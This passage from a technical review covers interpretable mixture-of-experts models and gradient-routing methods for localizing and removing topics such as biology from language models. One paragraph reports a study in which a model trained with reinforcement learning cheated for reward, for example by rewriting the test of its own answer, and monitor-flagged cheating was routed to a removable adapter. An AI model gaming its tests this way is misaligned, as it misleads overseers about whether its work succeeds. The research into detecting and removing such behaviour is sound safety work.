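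Their results with programming languages look much stronger. They trained a version of Monet on code and measured the share of problems for which at least one of 100 attempts passed the tests. Removing the Python experts reduced this share from 31.6 to 1.1 percent for Python, but only from 27.4 to 26.5 percent for C++. Removing the JavaScript experts had a smaller effect on JavaScript, lowering its score from 30.4 to 21.3 percent, even though it had the most assigned experts, about 11 percent of the total compared with under 4 percent for Python.

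In the published examples, after the Python experts were removed, the model responded to one unfinished Python function with a shell script and to another with code resembling C. It may still have been able to solve the problems. Removing an expert that only selects the right syntax would lower the score as much as removing one that contains all the model's knowledge of Python, so the near-zero score is weak evidence that the removed experts contained all of that knowledge.

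Individual experts are not always as clean as the averages suggest. One that Park and colleagues list under biology responds to "species" and "extinction", but also to the fragment "tort" in "tortoiseshell", "tortilla" and "tortured". Others look convincing, including one for US states and one that responds to "Bay" in "Bayesian" while a different expert responds to "Bay Area". These are selected examples, and Park and colleagues acknowledge having no quantitative test of the descriptions.

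### Meaning in combinations

Even if every expert had a simple description, combinations of experts could still represent other concepts. *Interpretable by Construction*, a status report by a developer of models similar to Monet, describes single-concept experts as a goal the project has not yet reached. In a comment on the post, a reader explains how training for accurate prediction could move superposition into combinations of units. One unit active alone might mean "dog", another alone "cat", and both together "bird". Someone who examined each unit separately would miss "bird".

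This would be relocation in the strict sense, and it is possible because the developer's model allows up to 12 active experts per layer for each token. The developer plans to check whether pairs of experts are active together more often than their separate frequencies predict. That alone wouldn't be conclusive evidence of relocation, since concepts also occur together in text. For example, "cat" and "dog" appear in the same articles, so their experts could be active together even if each represented only one concept. A better test would be whether a pair of experts predicts something that neither predicts when active alone.

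### The cost of many experts, and a model with eight

Lasy and colleagues object to making routing interpretable with very large numbers of experts. Typical models have 8 to 128 per layer, and scaling laws suggest that much larger numbers waste computation. The objection applies to Monet, though for a slightly different reason. Monet evaluates all its expert halves on every token and needs about 8 percent more computation than a dense model of similar size, so it loses the computational savings that led developers to use experts. Losing them makes adoption unlikely, but it doesn't weaken the evidence that finer experts are more selective.

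The objection doesn't apply to MoE-X, the model from *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*. MoE-X has eight experts per layer and runs two of them. It is designed to make neurons easier to interpret by having fewer of them active. Its experts use ReLU, and its router picks the experts it predicts will have the fewest active neurons.

Running every expert to count its active neurons would defeat the purpose of routing, so the router estimates the number. It treats an expert's weights as random draws and calculates the mean m and standard deviation s that the neurons' inputs should then have. The share of active neurons is about

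$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{s}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z. At m/s = −1, about 16 percent of the neurons would be active, and at −2 about 2 percent. These estimates closely matched the experts' actual sparsity.

This rule does not refer to concepts. An expert may have few active neurons because those neurons fit the token precisely, or because the expert has learned nothing relevant. Only the prediction loss steers the router away from the second kind of expert.

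Chess is a useful test because the position on the board determines which concepts are correct. Models learned to predict the moves in written game records. The coverage score is the F1 score of the neuron that best detects each board property, averaged over all the properties. The reconstruction score measures how well the position can be recovered from the neurons together.

| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
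|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Standard experts | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| Standard experts, new router | 0.404 | 0.740 |
| ReLU experts, standard router | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| MoE-X (ReLU experts, new router) | 0.428 | 0.840 |
| Monet, higher-scoring version | 0.312 | 0.528 |

MoE-X has the highest scores, but its new router contributes little. Most of the improvement over standard experts comes from ReLU, which cut the number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166 out of 4,096. Monet scored below the dense model on both measures. The paper suggests this is because Monet's paired halves can't act independently. Monet's low scores don't contradict the removal results, which concern broad subjects rather than chessboard properties.

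The coverage score also favors models with more neurons to choose from, as the best-probe scores of Herbst and colleagues did. The models with eight experts have 16,384 neurons per layer, compared with 4,096 in the dense model. In a preliminary experiment in the same paper, a dense model with 8,192 neurons reached a coverage of 0.53, higher than any score in the table. The settings may differ, but width alone evidently raises coverage a great deal.

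A language model described 1,000 random neurons and used the descriptions to predict when they would be active on ordinary text. The test passages covered all levels of activation, which avoids the main weakness of the SoLU ratings. The small MoE-X did about as well as a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2. This is decent evidence that many of its neurons are readable, but it provides little evidence about whole experts. Nobody removed neurons to see what the model would lose.

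### A router that compares directions

In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) change how the router measures the match between a token and an expert. Their models have eight layers with 1,024 experts each, and every expert is a single neuron with one input direction and one output direction. The router converts the token's residual vector into a direction in a 64-dimensional space, where each expert also has a direction, called its centroid. It picks the four experts whose centroids have the highest cosine similarity with the token's direction. In one version, each layer does this three times, updating the token's vector after each round.

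Ternovtsii and Bilak call these experts "monosemantic by construction", but the rank-1 adapters of Ward and colleagues showed that a single direction can respond to several unrelated things. Ternovtsii and Bilak's own results also count against this claim. They listed the ten words that each expert's output promotes most, and judged about 15 percent of the experts to have one clear theme, such as "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier", and 65 percent to be moderately polysemantic. Most of the others handle common tokens and fragments or turn one kind of word into another.

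Their best-known example is the word "bank", which uses "86% different experts" after "muddy river" than after "The central". This figure is 100 percent minus the overlap, which is the number of shared experts divided by the number of distinct experts in the two sets combined. Two sets of four that share one expert contain seven distinct experts, so the overlap is 1/7, or 14 percent, and three of the four experts changed. In the third round the overlap was 33 percent, which is what two shared experts would give.

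The example shows that context affects which experts the router chooses, but not that the router separates the two meanings, because the contexts also differ in their other words and grammar. Comparing two sentences about rivers would show how much the choice of experts changes when the meaning stays the same.

The interventions provide better evidence, because they show that these experts affect the output in the way their labels suggest. Moving the router's direction toward the centroid of an expert for time words raised their probability in 43 of 44 prompts, with a median increase of 321 percent. Replacing the output direction of an expert for places reduced the probability of place names by 46 percent on relevant prompts and changed nothing on control prompts. The lack of change on control prompts is weaker evidence of purity than it seems, because an expert that doesn't run on a prompt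 can't affect the output.

The same problem weakens the comparison with random experts. Blocking the time expert cut the probability of time words by 34 percent, while blocking a random expert had no effect. But with only 4 of 1,024 experts running, a random expert is almost certainly inactive already, so blocking another active expert would have been a fairer control.

Control doesn't depend on the new geometry either, since experts with an ordinary router responded to steering about as well. Ternovtsii and Bilak see transparency as the new geometry's advantage, because centroids let them find experts without running test prompts. However, they labeled the experts using their output directions, which single-neuron experts have under any router. The models are also small, with 76 to 84 million parameters, and were trained only on Wikipedia articles.

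With the time expert blocked, the model still gave time words about two thirds of their original probability. Also blocking up to 99 of the expert's neighbors made almost no difference. The remaining probability must therefore come from more distant experts, other layers or attention, and the experiment can't distinguish between them. Retraining the model after the removal, as Shilov and colleagues did with biology, would at least show how much knowledge was left, but none of these studies tried it.

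## Controlling which parameters learn from which data

Shilov and colleagues deleted biology from a Wikipedia model that was an ordinary transformer, with no router and no missing connections. During training, articles labeled as biology could change only a small reserved set of weights. This method uses labels to control what each part of the network learns without changing the connections, whereas constraining the connections leaves what each part learns to training.

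### Blocking gradients

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, let each training example change only some of a network's weights by blocking the gradients to the others. They apply a mask m, usually made of ones and zeros, to the activations a of a layer:

$$a' = m\,a + (1-m)\,\text{stop}(a)$$

The function "stop" returns its input unchanged but blocks the gradient on the way back, so the mask affects learning without affecting the output. If a layer has four neurons and the mask is (1, 1, 0, 0), all four contribute to the prediction, but the training example can change only the weights that lead into the first two.

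They tested this on an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The encoder turned images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. Images of 0 to 4 could train the encoder only through one half of these numbers, and images of 5 to 9 only through the other half. A penalty on the absolute values of the numbers discouraged the encoding of unnecessary information in either half. An autoencoder trained on only five of the digits still produces encodings from which the other five can be reconstructed well, so separating the training data would not have been enough.

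To check the result, Cloud and colleagues trained two more decoders, each to reconstruct all ten digits from one half of the encoding. The decoder given the half reserved for 5 to 9 reproduced those digits well but drew nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. This is unusually direct evidence, since a nonlinear decoder trained to recover the missing information recovered almost none. It supports the purity of that half and, within the 32-number encoding, the completeness of the other half for the digits 0 to 4. But the result comes from a setting where every image was correctly labeled and the two groups of digits did not overlap.

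### Absorption

Labels for real text are incomplete. If developers remove every document labeled as biology, the model still learns biology from the documents their classifier missed. Gradient routing seems to affect unlabeled examples as well as labeled ones. Without this effect, it would have little advantage over filtering.

In a language model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues reserved one entry of the residual stream for the word "California". Whenever that was the next word, they blocked the gradients to all other entries in layers 6 to 18. After training, the reserved entry matched the model's output direction for "California" best, followed by those for Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Florida, even though Cloud and colleagues had blocked no gradients for those words. They call this absorption, meaning that the reserved part also learns from related examples without labels.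 The result is also evidence against purity, because the entry for California came to represent other states too.

They suggest that labeled examples create useful features in the reserved part, and that these features also improve predictions on related unlabeled examples, leaving less error for the rest of the network to learn from. For example, suppose a network should output 1 for Spanish text and computes r₁r₂ + g₁g₂, where the r's are reserved weights and the g's are general ones. If the loss is half the squared error, an unlabeled example changes g₁ in proportion to the error times g₂, and r₁ in proportion to the error times r₂.

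| State of the network | Error | Change in r₁ | Change in g₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four weights at 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.098 | 0.098 |
| Labeled examples have raised r₁ and r₂ to 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.162 | 0.018 |

The general weights now learn less, both because the error is smaller and because the reserved weights are more sensitive to the example. If training continues in small steps until the error is gone, the general weights produce about 1 percent of the output instead of half. The same feedback made Brokman and Gilboa's identical branches specialize, except that here the labels determine which part learns faster.

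Absorption requires the reserved part to be active on unlabeled text. Cloud and colleagues labeled only some of the stories about forests and trees, then tried to remove the topic from a small model. Gradient routing raised the loss on these stories by more than filtering did. A design with a separate expert for the topic failed, because the unlabeled stories went entirely to the other expert.

### Selective gradient masking

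Blocking gradients at the activations has two drawbacks. It changes the gradients that reach all earlier layers, and it leaves the weights that lead out of the blocked neurons free to learn from the example. Shilov and colleagues avoid both by calculating every gradient normally and only then setting some of them to zero. They reserve a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer and treat the remaining parameters as general. With Spanish as the reserved topic, training works as follows:

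| Text | Forward pass | Backward pass | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled Spanish | Whole model | Gradients of general weights set to zero | Reserved |
| Labeled English | Reserved weights set to zero | Normal | General |
| Unlabeled | Whole model | Normal | Both |

Switching off the reserved weights for some of the English text trains the rest of the model to work without them, as it must once they are removed.

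In the bilingual model with 64 million parameters, Shilov and colleagues labeled a quarter of the English stories and then withheld the labels of a growing share of the Spanish ones. To measure how much Spanish reached the general weights, they trained ordinary models on all the English text plus various amounts of Spanish. This told them how much Spanish an ordinary model needs to reach a given loss. When a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, had no label, the masked model without its reserved part predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. They define leakage as the ratio of the two:

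$$\text{leakage} = \frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.007$$

Filtering has a leakage of 1 by this definition, because an ordinary model learns from every Spanish token the filter misses. With up to 40 percent of the Spanish text unlabeled, leakage in this model stayed between 0.005 and 0.02.

Leakage fell consistently as model size rose from 8 million to 64 million parameters. The reserved part stayed at 64 neurons and one head per layer, and its share of the neurons fell from 12.5 to 3.1 percent, so growth in the reserved part can't explain the drop. But the largest model also trained on about eight times as much text as the smallest, so the leaked share can fall even if the leaked amount does not. The leakage values may also be somewhat too low, because Shilov and colleagues left out their usual correction for the extremely low probabilities that a model can give Spanish words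 after the removal.

### Is absorption the reason?

If absorption explains the low leakage, unlabeled Spanish text should mostly change the reserved weights. To check this, Shilov and colleagues calculated unmasked gradients on new stories and divided their size by the size of the weights. Spanish stories produced much larger relative gradients in the reserved weights than in the general ones, and English stories did the opposite. But the general weights received gradients of similar size from both languages, and the researchers suggest that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size. The model had been trained with complete labels, so the test shows where unlabeled text would be learned once Spanish is localized, but not how Spanish becomes localized when labels are missing from the start.

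Later evidence is mixed. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) added two adapters to a frozen model with 8 billion parameters. They trained the adapters with reinforcement learning on puzzles where the model could earn the reward by cheating, for example by rewriting the test of its own answer. Cheating that a monitor detected could update only one adapter. Removing this adapter reduced cheating from as much as 38 percent of attempts to almost none. But the kinds of cheating the monitor couldn't detect hardly appeared during training, so the adapter had little undetected cheating to absorb. In exploratory tests in simpler environments, gradient sizes did not differ strongly between the two adapters. Ward and colleagues call their evidence for absorption weak and point out that a smaller error alone could also reduce what the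 rest of the model learns.

### Removing biology from Wikipedia

The Wikipedia experiment used the labels of a real classifier, which assigned 3.7 percent of the text to biology. In each layer, the reserved part was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons. Shilov and colleagues expressed each final loss as the share of its training compute that an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss:

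| Model | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and earth science | General topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked, reserved part removed | 1% | 62% | 95% |
| Trained without biology articles | 5% | 93% | 110% |
| Trained without biology and related articles | 4% | 33% | 115% |

The filtered models exceed 100 percent on general topics because they used the same compute on fewer subjects. On general topics, masking was equivalent to losing 5 or 6 percent of the compute (the paper gives both figures). The loss on biology rose across many words, not just a few extreme ones. An experiment with military topics gave similar results.

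In the relearning test, the masked model recovered biology about as slowly as the filtered models. But a generally weaker model might also learn more slowly, so Shilov and colleagues repeated the comparison with filtered models whose training they stopped early, when their loss on general topics was about the same as the masked model's. This time, the masked model relearned biology about as slowly as the filtered model trained without biology articles. Its loss fell faster at the beginning, so some biology had probably survived in an easily recoverable form.

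Slow relearning is stronger evidence than a wiring diagram that all the biology knowledge was removed, because the diagram can't rule out a second copy in an unconnected block. Relearning uses all the remaining weights, so any leftover knowledge can speed it up, wherever it is stored and however it is encoded.

However, although the method had kept biology out of the general weights, the reserved part, one head and 64 neurons per layer, hadn't learned much of it either. Even before the removal, the masked model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model 15 percent of the way through training. A less strict version reserved 256 neurons and let biology articles also update the embeddings and the weights leading out of the MLPs. It reached 70 percent before the removal and fell to 12 percent afterward. Its removable part contained more biology, but more also remained in the rest of the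 model than after filtering.

### Separate modules for several topics

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues made the same trade-off adjustable in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). In every layer, they added a small MLP for each of several topics alongside a large general MLP that is always active. Text on a topic always updates that topic's MLP, and it updates the general weights with a probability the developer chooses. Their measure is similar to the one for Wikipedia, and a score of 1 means the model is as good as an ordinary model trained on everything.

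In a model trained on children's stories, a probability of 0 gave a score of 0.88 on topics whose module was active and 0.69 on topics whose module was removed. A probability of 1 raised these scores to 1.04 and 0.89. Sharing what a topic teaches improves the model, but it also leaves more of the topic behind when the module is gone. (A model that has never seen a topic still scores well above zero because most of the language is the same.)

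Roland and colleagues also trained a model with 400 million parameters on web text, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Half of the text had no label. Without its modules, the model scored 0.60 on these topics, compared with 0.85 for a model trained on filtered data. This supports the earlier results on missing labels, though they haven't tested directly whether absorption is the cause.

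With complete labels, the modules matched filtering closely from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The scores on removed topics fell as the models grew, but they fell for filtered models too, so the trend is not evidence that modules localize better at larger scale. Roland and colleagues suspect that larger models gain more from text on a topic, and that models trained without that text miss this gain. They trained only one model of each kind at 2 and 5 billion parameters, sizes still much smaller than frontier models, and nobody has measured leakage from unlabeled text across that range.

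### Good performance after removal is not purity

The model keeps its English after losing the reserved part, so it doesn't need that part for English. The labeled quarter of the English stories taught the rest of the model to work without the reserved weights. But the reserved part may still have learned some English along with Spanish, because the other three quarters of the English stories had no label, so they passed through the reserved weights and could change them.

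An experiment without this second kind of training shows that a reserved part can learn much besides its intended concept. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers of a 700-million-parameter model. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on general web text, so the neurons had evidently contributed much to predicting general text. After brief retraining on web text and two virology documents, the loss was still 0.18 higher on virology, but only 0.03 higher on web text.

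Roland and colleagues examined individual words in three sentences. Removing the nuclear physics module made "fission" and "scission" harder to predict and hardly affected ordinary words. This is good evidence that the removal is selective, but their training also teaches the general weights to work without the modules. A direct test of purity would have to examine what the module computes on other topics. Ward and colleagues warn that useful skills can end up in the removable adapter, because every attempt the monitor doesn't flag updates both adapters.

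### Moving knowledge after training

Masking controls where new learning goes, so it is much less effective once a model already knows the topic. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried it on three trained mixture-of-experts models. To each layer they added eight experts, copied from those the model used more for biology text than for general text. They then let biology text update only the new experts and general text only the old ones, and added penalties to steer each kind of text to its own experts. Finally, they removed the new experts and applied RMU, which suppresses knowledge through further training, to the rest. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, where guessing scores 25 percent. The last column shows the effect of ordinary fine-tuning on instructions that contained no life-science data.

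| Model | Original | New experts removed | After RMU | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 83.2% | 62.9% | 32.4% | 63.0% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 64.3% | 29.6% | 64.6% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 78.9% | 70.2% | 33.6% | 55.7% |

Removing the new experts had an effect specific to them, since removing equally many random experts from Intern-S2 changed almost nothing. But most of the knowledge stayed in the old experts, attention and other shared parts. RMU seems to have mainly hidden this knowledge, because fine-tuning two models brought the score back almost exactly to its pre-RMU level, while the same training changed the original models' scores by about one point at most. The score recovered less when Jin and colleagues put the new experts back during fine-tuning and removed them afterward, which suggests that these experts took up some of what the model would otherwise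 have relearned elsewhere.

### Labels and borders

All these methods need someone to choose the topic and label at least some examples of it. Missing labels do limited damage, but inconsistent labels may do more. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) uses reserved neurons to isolate passages that a model memorizes because they repeat in its training data. Each repetition has to activate the same neurons, and isolation became less effective when half of the identifying labels were inconsistent.

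Topics also overlap. The masked Wikipedia model lost much more medicine, chemistry and earth science than the model trained without biology articles. Some of that may be biology that the filter missed in medical articles, and some may be medicine that should have stayed, but we can't tell from the loss how much of each there is. In Intern-S2, accuracy on MMLU's biology and health subjects was 68.2 percent after Jin and colleagues' full procedure and 85.8 percent after RMU alone. On all other subjects, the two versions differed by only one point.
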